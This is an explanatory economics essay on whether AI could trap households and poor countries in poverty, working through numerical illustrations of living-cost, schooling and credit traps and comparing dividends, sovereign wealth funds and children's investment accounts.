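Ghatak (2024), in *Amitava Bose Memorial Lecture*, distinguishes traps caused by friction from traps caused by scarcity. The schooling trap involves friction, because a poor student would profit from studying if she could borrow on the same terms as a rich student. The living-cost trap involves scarcity, because even in a perfect credit market, a household that borrows at 10 percent to invest at 10 percent gains nothing.

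There is good evidence that immediate needs can crowd out investment. Bandiera and colleagues describe an experiment in rural Zambia, where farmers who run short of food before the harvest often work for richer neighbors and neglect their own fields. When researchers offered loans repayable after the harvest, farmers spent more time on their own land and grew 9 percent more maize. They repaid more than 95 percent of the loans. These farmers needed help only until the harvest, but a household whose wages never again covered its living costs would need help indefinitely.

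### What a return gap can and cannot do

Suppose a household earns $25,000, lives on $20,000 and invests the other $5,000 every year. At a 10 percent return, it would have $1 million after 32 years. At 5 percent, it would need 49 years, which is longer than most careers. The lower return would delay the household by 17 years but not stop it from reaching $1 million.

If the wage is only $5,000, small investors who earn 5 percent face a threshold of $300,000, twice what they would face at 10 percent. A return gap therefore makes a trap bigger when wages are below living costs, but in this illustration it cannot create one when wages are above them.

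The illustration assumes that people save everything they can, but they might not save if the return is too low. Suppose people save only when they can earn at least 6 percent, and only millionaires can make the investments that pay 10 percent. Everyone else would spend their spare income each year and never become millionaires, even though they could by saving. Starting wealth would determine who was rich, but everyone else would not be in absolute poverty, because their wages would still cover their living costs.

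If everyone earned the same return and saved the same share of it, poorer families would be left behind but not trapped, because their wealth would grow, but only as fast as that of richer families. Suppose one family has $10,000 and another has $1 million, and both save half of a 10 percent return. After 47 years, each is about ten times as rich, and the second family still has a hundred times as much as the first.

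This comparison assumes that the poorer family has some other income to live on. Its $10,000 earns $1,000 a year, and nobody could live on the $500 left after saving half. With living costs of $20,000 and no wages, a family would need $400,000 before it could save half its return. Assuming equal saving rates therefore rules out the living-cost trap. Equal saving rates also wouldn't help the quarter of Americans with no wealth, because they have no returns to save.

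The threshold also matters for Trammell and Patel's warning about families that spend their fortunes. With no wages and a 10 percent return, a family that spends down from $1 million to $500,000 still earns $50,000 a year and can rebuild, although more careful families will stay ahead. If it falls to $190,000, it is below the threshold and will keep getting poorer.

### How long would people have to prepare?

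In the "permanent underclass" story that City Journal describes, people have a limited time to build wealth. The living-cost threshold gives a rough idea of how long they would need. Suppose savings earn 3 percent a year now, but later the wage drops to $5,000 and the return rises to 10 percent. Someone who lives on $20,000 a year would need $150,000 by then to cover their living costs. They could save that much in about nine years if they earn $35,000 now, but would need about 58 years if they earn $21,000.

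Age would matter as much as pay. Two equally able people earning $35,000 could end up on opposite sides of the threshold because one started work ten years before wages fell and the other only two. Anyone who reached adulthood afterwards would depend on what their parents could give them.

### The schooling trap in an AI economy

The schooling trap could grow, shrink or vanish. In the earlier example of Galor and Zeira's model, school costs 10, skilled workers earn 24, unskilled workers earn 0.8 in each period, and families that inherit less than 6 end up poor. The table changes one number at a time.

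| Change | Threshold | Poor steady state | Rich steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| Skilled wage falls to 22 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Skilled wage falls to 19 | None | 4 | None |
| Unskilled wage halves to 0.4 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| Schooling cost halves to 5 | None | None | 33 |

A modest fall in the skilled wage traps some families that would otherwise escape. In the earlier example, the family that started with 7 escaped. At a skilled wage of 22, it sends one generation to school, but repaying the loan leaves the next with only 6.5. That generation doesn't go to school, and the family falls towards 4.

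A larger fall, to below 20, removes the trap because no family can stay skilled forever. Children with large inheritances still gain from going to school, but each generation leaves less than the last, until the family can no longer afford school. Below 17, schooling isn't worth the money for anyone, however rich. In both cases, every family ends up at the same low steady state, and a grant for school fees would have no lasting effect.

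If AI halves the unskilled wage instead, the threshold stays at 6 but the poor steady state drops from 4 to 2. Poor families then need a much larger grant to escape.

Cheaper schooling has the opposite effect. If AI tutors cut its cost from 10 to 5, even a student who inherits nothing does better by borrowing for school, and every family eventually reaches 33. The skilled wage would have to fall below 11, less than half its starting value, for the trap to return. AI could therefore lower skilled wages considerably and still leave poor families more mobile than before, provided it made training much cheaper.

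Tuition is only part of the cost. A student also has to cover her living expenses while she studies, and she may have to prove her skills to employers. *Endogenous Poverty Traps in Continuous Time* (2026) models a fixed cost of proving one's ability to move into better-paid work. It links a higher cost to automation's removal of middle-skill jobs since the 1990s, which means workers need a larger jump in skill to move up. If the pay gap stays the same, a higher cost raises the wealth threshold and deepens the trap. The link to automation is an interpretation of the model, not an estimate of how much AI has raised the cost.

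Some of the trapped people in that model can afford to pay but choose not to, because paying would leave them so far from the richer steady state that the better job would not be worth it. Student loans alone might therefore not help them. If AI made it easy for anyone to produce impressive coursework, proving one's ability could become more expensive even as learning became cheaper.

### Cows and shares

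The main reason for a poverty trap in a Bangladeshi village is that a family needs the full price of a cow before it can earn anything from one. This does not apply to publicly traded AI companies, because someone with $10 in an index fund earns the same percentage return as someone with $10,000.

Investing in private companies can require substantial income or wealth. US securities rules have long reserved most private share offerings for "accredited" investors, generally people who earn more than $200,000 a year or have more than $1 million besides their home. Private funds can also set a minimum stake. But a minimum keeps people poor only if they have no way to build up to it. A household that saves $5,000 a year in an index fund earning 5 percent would reach a $250,000 minimum in about 26 years.

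Savers could also pool their money. Two hundred people with $5,000 each would have $1 million to invest. Trammell and Patel point out that if large investments earn more, small owners would gain by giving their capital to a few big investors for a proportional share of the profits. The small owners would have to trust those investors and pay fees, though. Banks already pool small savings and lend some of the money to private companies, but depositors receive a low return.

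AI could lower some of these costs. If good investment advice costs $1,000 a year, it uses up a 10 percent return on $10,000 but only a hundredth of the same return on $1 million. If an AI adviser charged $10 a year, the person with $10,000 would also lose only a hundredth of their return. Trammell and Patel expect that everyone with the same budget for advice will eventually get equally good advice, but richer investors could still buy more of it.

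AI could also make it cheaper to start a business by doing the bookkeeping, design and legal paperwork. That would lower the fixed cost that seemed to hold back some business owners in Hyderabad. But if anyone could start the same business for $100, competition would drive down profits, and much of the gain would go to customers as lower prices. Lower prices would still help people below the living-cost threshold, even if few of them earned a living as entrepreneurs.

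Easy access to shares does not remove the living-cost threshold, because the obstacle is a household's total wealth rather than the price of any one asset. A household with $50,000 can invest all of it in an excellent fund, but if it is $15,000 short of its living costs every year, it has to sell shares to cover the gap.

### Losing wages means losing collateral

Many people with little wealth can borrow today because lenders expect them to earn. Trammell and Patel note that Americans with negative wealth have borrowed against future wages. A medical student who owns nothing, for example, may still be likely to repay a loan.

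Suppose living costs are $20,000 a year and a lender counts on receiving a third of any income above that. A worker earning $35,000 can then promise $5,000 a year, which supports a loan of about $62,000 over twenty years at 5 percent interest. If the wage falls to $25,000, the worker can promise only $1,667 a year, and the loan shrinks to about $21,000. A 29 percent pay cut therefore reduces borrowing power by two thirds, and at a wage of $20,000 the worker can't borrow at all.

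This matters most to people with a project that would earn more than the interest on a loan, such as a business or a useful course. They could face a credit trap just as their wages became too low to save from. If lenders had to rely on assets alone, people who already owned assets would find it much easier to borrow.

A lender could instead take the new equipment as security, as in the hire-purchase contracts in Pakistan. How well this works depends on how fast the equipment loses value. At 30 percent a year, a $10,000 set of chips is worth $7,000 after one year and $4,900 after two. If the borrower repays the principal in equal parts over four years, she owes $7,500 after one year and $5,000 after two, so a small down payment would protect the lender. If she repaid it over ten years, she would still owe $8,000 after two, far more than the chips were worth. Loans for AI hardware would therefore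 need fast repayment, the same feature that made ordinary microcredit unsuitable for investments that take time to pay off.

### The best case for a trap

The case for a trap begins with wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages as depending on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital. In this model, wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if machines eventually become able to do everything people can do.

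Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses. In a rich country, wages could fail to cover ordinary living costs well before they fell that far.

Barnett argues that AI could multiply faster than the things workers need to be productive. Suppose the shares of income stay fixed at 60 percent for labor, 35 percent for capital and 5 percent for land. If AI increases the effective number of workers a hundredfold while everything else stays the same, wages fall by 84 percent. A worker on $30,000 would then earn a little under $5,000, about the wage in the living-cost illustration.

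If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall by only 21 percent, and technology that is 26 percent more productive would make up the loss. The near-term danger is therefore a shortage of factories, roads and other physical capital. Barnett thinks faster innovation could prevent a wage collapse for many years, but expects innovation to slow eventually as it approaches physical limits. Limited land and energy would then hold wages down, and food could become more expensive as AI competed with farms for land.

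Humans may always have something useful to do because, as some people argue, they will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning work at which they are least bad relative to machines. But *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that this does not guarantee that the work will pay above any particular level. People still keep horses for entertainment, for example, but far fewer than before cars.

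If wages did stay below living costs, bad luck could gradually trap more households, even if most began above the threshold. Today someone who loses their savings can start saving again with their next paycheck. Without an adequate wage, a household that fell below the threshold because of a market crash, fraud or an expensive illness could not get back above it without help.

### The best case against a trap

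Fortune (2026) reported in September that AI had not caused mass job losses but seemed to be slowing wage growth, especially for the lowest-paid workers in the most exposed jobs. Wall Street economists found that the households most exposed to AI tended to own enough stock to absorb the risk. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* calls a permanent American underclass unlikely, partly because economists still disagree about whether AI will replace workers or mostly rearrange their jobs.

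Wages might hold up even if AI could do everything. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy where computing power keeps growing but is always finite, so using it for one job means not using it for another. A worker is worth at most what it would cost to do the same work with computers. If replacing an accountant for a year would take $40,000 of computing power, her wage can settle at $40,000. That wage would shrink towards zero as a share of the economy as the economy grew, but she could still pay her bills and buy shares.

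Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This would raise total output, because what they produced there would be worth more than the work they had given up. In an efficient market, no such gains would remain, so total wages cannot have fallen.

The argument is about total wages, and an individual's wages can still fall. Workers with scarce skills can earn a large premium while AI cannot do their last remaining task, then lose that premium suddenly once it can. An accountant's pay might drop from $90,000 to $40,000 overnight. She could still cover the $20,000 cost of living, but someone whose work computers could do for $5,000 could not.

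The zone without AI would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid it for both. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that even if it did not, the combined income from work, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That is reassuring for people who own land or have valuable skills, but not for people who own nothing and whose work has become cheap to replace.

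Living costs may fall too. Barnett worries about scarce land, but Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a home's price comes from the building or from being near other people. If robots could build cheaply and fewer people had to live near an office, housing might cost much less even if good land were scarce.

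High returns strengthen the case further, and Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5 percent in a fully automated economy. At a 50 percent return, a household with a $15,000 yearly shortfall would need only $30,000 in capital, which many families have now, before its wealth could start to grow. The conditions most likely to push wages below living costs could therefore also make a small amount of capital enough to live on, if small savers could get those returns.

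People with nothing would still need help, but in such a rich economy it might cost very little. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in great material comfort, and he sees no obvious problem with other people owning galaxies. He also calls this support charity, because people with neither capital nor valuable work would have no economic leverage. They would live well only as long as whoever controlled the wealth kept paying.

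## Could whole countries be trapped?

AI could slow the growth of poor countries, and might make some of them poorer, by reducing the value of the cheap labor that attracts investors. It is less clear whether AI could trap them. A country, like a household, is in a trap only if one large push would move it to a higher income that lasts. The evidence so far points more to slower catching up than to a permanent trap.

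### How poor countries have caught up

In a country with many workers and few machines, wages are low and one more machine raises output a lot. Both facts attract investors. A clothing company that pays workers $2 an hour instead of $20 can ship shirts across the world and still make a profit. Its factory brings equipment and know-how, other employers have to compete for the workers it trains, and wages rise.

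In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) credit export manufacturing with closing much of the gap between East Asia and rich countries. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to concentrate on growing rice, which suited its economy at the time. The country industrialized instead and, like its neighbors, moved from simple goods to more complex ones.

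Poor countries do not automatically catch up with rich ones. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, Britain was about four times as rich per person as India at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century.

### When capital can do the work

Korinek and Stiglitz worry that AI will take away the advantage of cheap labor. In their model, world output is

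Y = K^α × L^(1 − α),

where K is capital, L is labor and α is capital's share of income. A labor-saving invention raises α.

Suppose the world has 400 units of capital and 100 workers, and α is 0.5. Output is 200, of which 100 goes to wages. Forty of the workers live in a poor country that owns no capital, so its only income is their wages of 40. If α rises to 0.6, output grows to 230, but total wages fall to 92 and the poor country's income drops to 37. Income in the rest of the world rises from 160 to 193.

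Wages fall here because the increase in capital's share outweighs the gain in output. If the world had more than about 9 units of capital per worker instead of 4, the same invention would raise wages.

A country that owns some capital loses less, or gains. In this example, the break-even point is 0.86 units of capital per worker, about a fifth of the world average. Korinek and Stiglitz think China may already have changed enough to be among the winners. Nothing in the model stops a poor country from saving until it passes the break-even point, so that point is not the threshold of a poverty trap.

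As in their earlier model, the loss could be temporary if people build up more capital and no scarce resource absorbs the gains. Exporters of natural resources face a similar risk if AI helps the world use less of what they sell. Oil exporters could lose while exporters of rare earth metals do well.

The most serious case is a crowded country that sells textiles and imports food. If the price of textiles fell far enough, wages might no longer cover the cost of food. Many families would fall into the living-cost trap at once, and their government would have little income to tax.

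### Why capital might flow uphill

In textbook models, capital flows from rich countries to poor ones, where it is scarce. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, shows how robots could reverse the flow. It assumes that robots are close substitutes for workers and that the rich and poor countries differ only in how productive they are.

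The more productive country pays higher wages and has more buildings and ordinary equipment for robots to work with, so it starts with more robots. Suppose a robot that does one person's job costs $30,000 a year. An employer who pays a worker $50,000 a year would save $20,000 by switching to the robot, while an employer who pays $5,000 would lose money. If the robot's cost falls to $20,000, the first employer saves $30,000 per job, but the second would still lose money by switching.

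Better robots therefore raise the return on capital most in the rich country. Investors move money there, which leaves the poor country's workers with less equipment and lowers its output for a time. In a version of the model where robots replace only unskilled workers, the poor country's export prices and output may both fall permanently.

In this account, low wages protect workers from direct replacement, but not from competition with robots abroad. The mechanism applies mostly to the future, because it depends on machines that can do most kinds of work, including physical work.

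Other forecasts also show rich countries gaining more. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) model differences in countries' industries, readiness for AI, and access to data and technology. They conclude that AI will increase income inequality between countries and that better preparation and access would probably not remove the gap in growth.

In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, developing countries keep catching up, but more slowly. AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. Developing economies still grow faster, but by 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.9. The ratio of advanced to developing economies' total output would halve in about 56 years with AI, compared with about 25 at the original rates. Income per person would converge even more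 slowly, because populations are growing faster in developing countries.

These scenarios assume that AI use stays at current levels. The World Bank attributes about two thirds of the difference in productivity gains to wider use in advanced economies, so faster adoption in poor countries would change the result considerably.

### Traps between firms

A country could be trapped even if every family could borrow. In 1943, the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan suggested that many industries might be profitable if they grew together, although none could break even alone. A country would then need a "big push" to get them started.

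Suppose ten factories could each earn 15 if they had a railroad, which costs 100. One factory that paid for the railroad alone would lose 85. Six factories sharing the cost would lose 10 in total, seven would gain 5, and ten would gain 50. Because it takes at least seven factories to cover the cost, the country could remain without any or end up with all ten.

In *Industrialization and the Big Push*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny turned the idea into a formal model and found that it requires a link between firms beyond one firm's profits being spent on another's goods. A factory that loses money makes the country poorer, so if profits were the only link, it would discourage others from opening. The other link could be a shared railroad, or high factory wages, which workers spend on other firms' goods even if their own employer is losing money. It could also be investment that shifts income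 into the future, when other new factories will need customers.

In a companion paper, Murphy and colleagues add that income from farming or exports has to be spread widely enough to create demand for mass-produced goods, not just luxuries. If a few people owned the AI capital in a poor country, their profits might create little demand for what local factories make.

An investor who could build the whole railroad and charge each factory 12 would also solve the problem, if all ten factories came. This trap therefore depends on a failure of finance or coordination, as many household traps do. Exports also weaken the trap, because a factory that sells abroad does not need rich local customers, though it still needs power and roads.

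Economists disagree about how often such traps occur. *Big Push in Distorted Economies* (Buera, Hopenhayn and colleagues, 2021) models technologies that are more profitable when more firms adopt them. If this effect is strong enough, a country can get stuck in a steady state with low adoption because each firm is waiting for the others. Even with only one steady state, the effect can turn small distortions, such as rules that hold back productive firms, into large losses. Using data from the United States and India, Hopenhayn (2023) concludes that multiple steady states do not explain development in general, although they are possible in highly distorted economies.

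### Could electricity, skills or compute be the new railroad?

AI needs several things at once, so a big push might help. A data center is of little use without power and engineers, and engineers may leave a country that has no firms to hire them. The World Bank warns that investment in one area can return much less if a country neglects the others, and that data centers can sit idle where skills, start-ups or affordable energy are missing.

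Electricity and internet access resemble the railroad most closely. Fewer than half of people in low-income countries had electricity in 2023, and about a quarter used the internet in 2024. A basic fixed broadband subscription in these countries costs 29 percent of average monthly income. In sub-Saharan Africa, about three quarters of firms report power cuts.

Compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, is a less likely obstacle for countries that only want to use AI, because firms can rent it over the internet. But countries that want to build the most advanced models would have to compete with five American companies that plan to spend about $775 billion on capital in 2026, more than Argentina's yearly output.

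Data may be cheaper to supply. Most African languages have fewer than ten hours of clearly licensed audio that can be used to train AI. In Malawi, a partnership's agreements with broadcasters and government agencies increased the supply of high-quality Chichewa audio from about 35 hours to more than 10,000. The estimated cost was under $10 an hour, so 10,000 hours would cost less than $100,000. If missing data were the only barrier, a small investment would be enough to get a country out of the trap.

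Skills take much longer to build. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) estimates that the expected time for a country to leave the lowest-productivity group is about 65 years if its human capital is below a certain level and about 25 years if it is above. If each country's chance of leaving stayed constant from year to year, 54 percent of the countries below that level and 87 percent of those above it would have left after fifty years.

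This is a slow escape rather than a permanent trap, even though Imam and Temple describe a threshold. The comparison does not prove that schooling caused the difference, because countries with better schools may also have better governments. Imam and Temple think AI could narrow the gap if it makes learning and adapting technology cheaper, or widen it if it mostly helps skilled workers and capable firms.

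### Who has AI, and who uses it?

Most leading listed AI companies are based in the US or China, and most data centers are in rich countries. AI use has spread much more widely than ownership. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, whereas the internet took about 20 years to reach lower-income countries.

AI use per person still depends heavily on a country's income. By April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with roughly 5 percent in middle-income countries and 0.7 percent in low-income countries. The gap is larger when people who are offline are included, with nearly one in four people using ChatGPT in high-income countries and fewer than one in 500 in low-income countries.

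*Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds a similar pattern for Claude, which Singapore uses 4.6 times as much as expected for its population. It warns that AI could reverse the recent narrowing of gaps between countries if the countries that use it most also gain the most. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) cites Microsoft research that found the adoption gap between richer and poorer countries was still widening.

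The gap in AI use between developing countries and the US is smaller among businesses. In a World Bank survey of six developing countries, about a fifth of small firms used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the US. But access to AI does not guarantee a benefit. In Kenya, an AI business adviser helped owners who were already doing well but hurt struggling owners, who more often followed generic advice that did not suit their business.

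Low use also means less disruption for now. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 percent in high-income ones.

### Call centers and other exported services

Selling services abroad has given countries such as India and the Philippines another way to catch up, but AI can do some of that work. The World Bank warns that companies in rich countries may need fewer call-center and back-office workers overseas as AI takes over more of these tasks.

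In South Asia, job postings fell by 1.6 percent overall after ChatGPT's release, but by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace. The decline was larger among firms with close ties abroad. One possible reason is that multinationals can easily move automated tasks to another country, and another may be that local firms were slower to adopt AI.

The evidence on how AI affects outsourcing is mixed. On one large freelancing website, the number of jobs going to developing countries dropped by 39 percent in 2025. But the World Bank also cites studies in which AI increased outsourcing or made no measurable difference.

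Even small job losses in finance, information technology and professional services could matter, because these industries account for a larger share of growth than of jobs. In Kenya, they provided only 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019.

AI is also creating demand for exports from developing countries. Led by China, Mexico and Malaysia, they supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems. Malaysia spent decades assembling chips, and in 2025 a Malaysian company launched the country's first locally designed 7-nanometer chip. South Korea advanced in much the same way, but most poor countries have no such industry to build on.

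### How AI could speed up catching up

Poor countries lack expertise as well as capital, and AI can make expertise much cheaper. In a randomized trial in Ghana, Rori, a math tutor that works by text message, raised scores by about a year's worth of learning for roughly $5 per student. In Kenya, mothers with access to a health chatbot learned more and sought care more often. Some farmers in the Indian state of Telangana saved as much as $560 by using AI weather forecasts.

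AI has also become cheap. Between 2022 and 2024, the price of output from a model about as good as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to a few cents. Anyone can download open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen and adapt them to local languages. This makes it harder for a few companies to keep poor countries from using AI, although the share of notable new models that are open has fallen since 2020.

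The successes so far are mostly small projects. Only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. A medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. Better advice may not raise incomes much if a farmer cannot afford fertilizer or a clinic has no medicine.

International organizations mostly agree that the gains from AI will be uneven, but they differ in emphasis. The World Bank thinks developing countries have more to gain and less to fear from AI than rich ones. In July, a United Nations panel warned that AI could worsen global inequality (The News International, *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality*, 2026). In October, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said the AI boom was increasingly shaping countries' fortunes. Patel (2026)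 reported in *AI boom fuelling global growth but widening economic divide, IMF warns* that the boom's benefits were going to a small group.

The past record supports cautious optimism, though it comes from a time when investors needed workers. Kraay and McKenzie showed that the poorest fifth of countries grew for fifty years, so being poor has not usually prevented growth.

### Why a national dividend would stop at the border

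Within one country, a government can tax the people who gain from AI and pay those who lose. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no comparable system exists between countries, and that governments care mostly about their own citizens. They would welcome a universal basic income that covered everyone in the world, not just people born in countries that can afford one.

A US dividend would reach almost none of the roughly 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. Paying every American $1,000 a year would cost roughly $340 billion. The same money would give each of those 6.8 billion people $50, or each of the 838 million people in extreme poverty about $400.

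Poor countries would struggle to pay for dividends of their own, because most AI companies and their shareholders are abroad and much local business is informal and hard to tax. Korinek and Stiglitz want international rules that would let governments tax digital companies on sales within their borders. Such taxes would raise some money, but they would raise the most in countries whose people can already afford AI services.

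Some families in poor countries depend on wages earned in richer ones. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), a study of 141 countries, reports that the money migrants send home from Russia equals 37 percent of Tajikistan's output. Few jobs in Tajikistan are exposed to AI, but many in Russia are. If AI cut migrants' wages in Russia, a dividend for Russian citizens would not replace the money lost by families in Tajikistan.

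## Would dividends, public funds or capital grants work, and who would pay?

A dividend, public fund or capital grant could free people from the living-cost trap if it were large enough, but current US proposals would cover only a small part of a poor household's shortfall. The most ambitious, Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to give the public half of the largest AI companies, might pay each American about $1,000 a year. A much richer economy could afford far more, but actual payments would depend largely on whether the owners of capital could move it abroad or block the taxes that would fund them.

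### What each design does to the threshold

In the earlier illustration, a household that earns $5,000 and needs $20,000 to live on must own $150,000, at a 10 percent return, before its wealth can grow. A regular dividend lowers that threshold by adding to the household's income. A one-off grant moves the household closer to the threshold without changing it. A permanent stake does some of both because it is wealth that pays an income, though the household cannot sell it.

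| Policy | Threshold for the household's own wealth | Household with nothing | Household with $120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150,000 | $15,000 short every year | Gets poorer |
| Dividend of $5,000 a year | $100,000 | $10,000 short every year | Gets richer |
| One-off grant of $50,000 | $150,000 | Runs out of money in the fifth year | Gets richer |
| Locked stake of $50,000 that pays out 10 percent | $100,000 | $10,000 short every year | Gets richer |

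A $50,000 grant invested at 10 percent earns $5,000 a year, the same as the dividend, so either one lifts the same household out of the trap. Neither is enough for the household with nothing, which would need a dividend of $15,000 a year or a grant of $150,000.

A stake in a public fund is worth more to a household than a grant of the same size if large investors earn higher returns than small ones. If the fund earns 10 percent a year and the household can earn only 5 percent on its own, a $50,000 stake adds $5,000 to the household's yearly income, while a $50,000 grant adds $2,500.

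However, a fund that pays out everything it earns never grows. If it earns 10 percent a year, pays out 4 percent of its value and reinvests the rest, the dividend on a $50,000 stake starts at $2,000 and takes 35 years to reach $15,000. Such a fund would do more for the next generation than for people who were poor when wages fell.

### Should people be able to sell their stake?

A household that receives a $160,000 grant and then spends $20,000 on medical bills falls back below the threshold and will keep getting poorer. If it instead held a stake that the law barred it from selling or borrowing against, it could not lose the stake this way.

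Growiec and colleagues argue that universal basic capital, an ownership stake for everyone, would reduce inequality only if people could not transfer their stakes. Otherwise, households that could not cover their living costs would be the first to sell, people with money to spare would buy, and ownership would soon be concentrated again.

Locking the stake also prevents its owner from using it to start a business or pay for an emergency. Dynan and colleagues describe several options. At one extreme, each person would hold a claim on a public fund, which they could never trade and would have to convert into a pension in old age. At the other, young adults would receive shares in an index fund that they could sell at any time, perhaps with a penalty for selling early. In between, people could cash in their claims after certain life events.

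Trammell and Patel suggest that in a fully automated economy, governments might need to limit how fast people can spend their wealth.

### Half of the AI companies

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned investment fund. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Because the companies would pay in stock, the main cost would fall on existing shareholders. If a company with 100 million shares issued another 100 million to the fund, each existing shareholder's percentage of the company would halve.

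Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them so that the public got a stake in the AI part. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and vote its shares.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that his proposed fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. Divided among about 340 million people, that comes to about $20,600 each. A 5 percent yearly payout, the rate the office uses, would give each person about $1,030 a year, and a more cautious 4 percent would give about $820.

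In the illustration, $820 a year would lower the threshold from $150,000 to $141,800. The fund would need about $128 trillion, or 18 times as much as Sanders's office expects, to pay everyone $15,000 a year at a 4 percent payout. If it also paid for health care and housing, as Sanders wants, it would have less left for dividends but could also lower the threshold by reducing living costs.

Mollenkamp wrote in Roll Call in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

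### What the AI companies propose

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas it calls "early and exploratory". They include a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The Decoder reports that the paper also recommends higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June and later announced grants for researchers to develop the ideas.

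The Free Press Journal reported in July that OpenAI was discussing donating up to 5 percent of its shares to the federal government to start such a fund. The two sides had not agreed on final terms. For every $1 trillion that OpenAI is worth, a 5 percent stake would be worth about $147 per American and would pay each about $6 a year at a 4 percent payout.

Sam Altman wants every leading AI company to make a similar gift, according to *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post that criticizes the plan. The post argues that the sum either depends on hype or is far too small to cover the damage AI may do. Sanders's estimate implies a combined company value of $14 trillion. If companies worth that much took part, 5 percent would pay each American about $80 a year.

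In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At around 5 percent, it would expand the investment accounts that the US government already provides for children. At around 10 percent, it would extend unemployment insurance and help with basic needs. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, a universal basic income, wealth funds and new taxes might become necessary, though the company says it is not yet ready to endorse specific policies for that case.

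Its chief executive, Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, governments could pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax.

These companies have an interest in the outcome. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) recalls that in January Amodei warned other billionaires that if they did not support a good version of higher taxes, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". A company that offers 5 percent may be trying to avoid losing 50 percent, though this does not make the proposals wrong.

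### Accounts for children

Only one of these schemes, the children's accounts, already exists. Under a 2025 law, the government deposits $1,000 in an investment account for each eligible American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money earned 10 percent a year, the child would have about $5,600 at 18.

To give each child $150,000 by that age, the government would have to deposit about $27,000 at birth. With around 3.6 million births a year, that would cost roughly $100 billion a year, about a fiftieth of the cost of paying every American $15,000 a year. But the cost depends heavily on the rate of return. At 5 percent, the threshold would rise to $300,000, the deposit to about $125,000, and the yearly cost to around $450 billion.

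The cost is also low because the scheme excludes everyone already born. The first recipients would not benefit for 18 years. Anthropic wants to extend the accounts to young adults and to workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, and to fund them partly with shares in AI companies. It acknowledges that the accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. Anthropic would also let people withdraw money for retraining or moving, which could help them earn more but would leave them with less capital if the new job disappeared too.

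### What Alaska's dividend shows

Alaska has the best-known dividend of this kind. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident, often between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, from a fund built on oil revenue. In a 2022 study cited by Dynan and colleagues, Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states with similar trends before the payments began. They found no overall effect on employment, although more people worked part-time. One likely reason employment didn't fall is that residents spent the money locally, which created jobs and made up for anyone who chose to work less.

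A dividend of Sanders's size would therefore probably not cause many people to stop working. The evidence is a weaker guide to the effect of $15,000 a year, which might be much larger. It also doesn't show whether a dividend frees people from a living-cost trap, because most Alaskans can earn enough to live on.

Alaska's experience also shows that politicians can cut a public dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money set aside for payments, and the state supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so. Alaskans do not own shares in the fund, so their payments depend on what politicians approve each year.

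Alaska also had an unusually easy source of money, since nobody could move its oil fields to another state. AI companies and their data centers are more mobile.

### Who should pay for a basic income?

A universal basic income of $15,000 a year would cost the US more than $5 trillion, or about a sixth of national output. Dynan and colleagues compare this with all current federal spending apart from defense and interest. The net cost would be lower, because many people would pay at least $15,000 more in tax and so return what they received. If output grew tenfold and prices stayed the same, the gross cost would fall below 2 percent of output.

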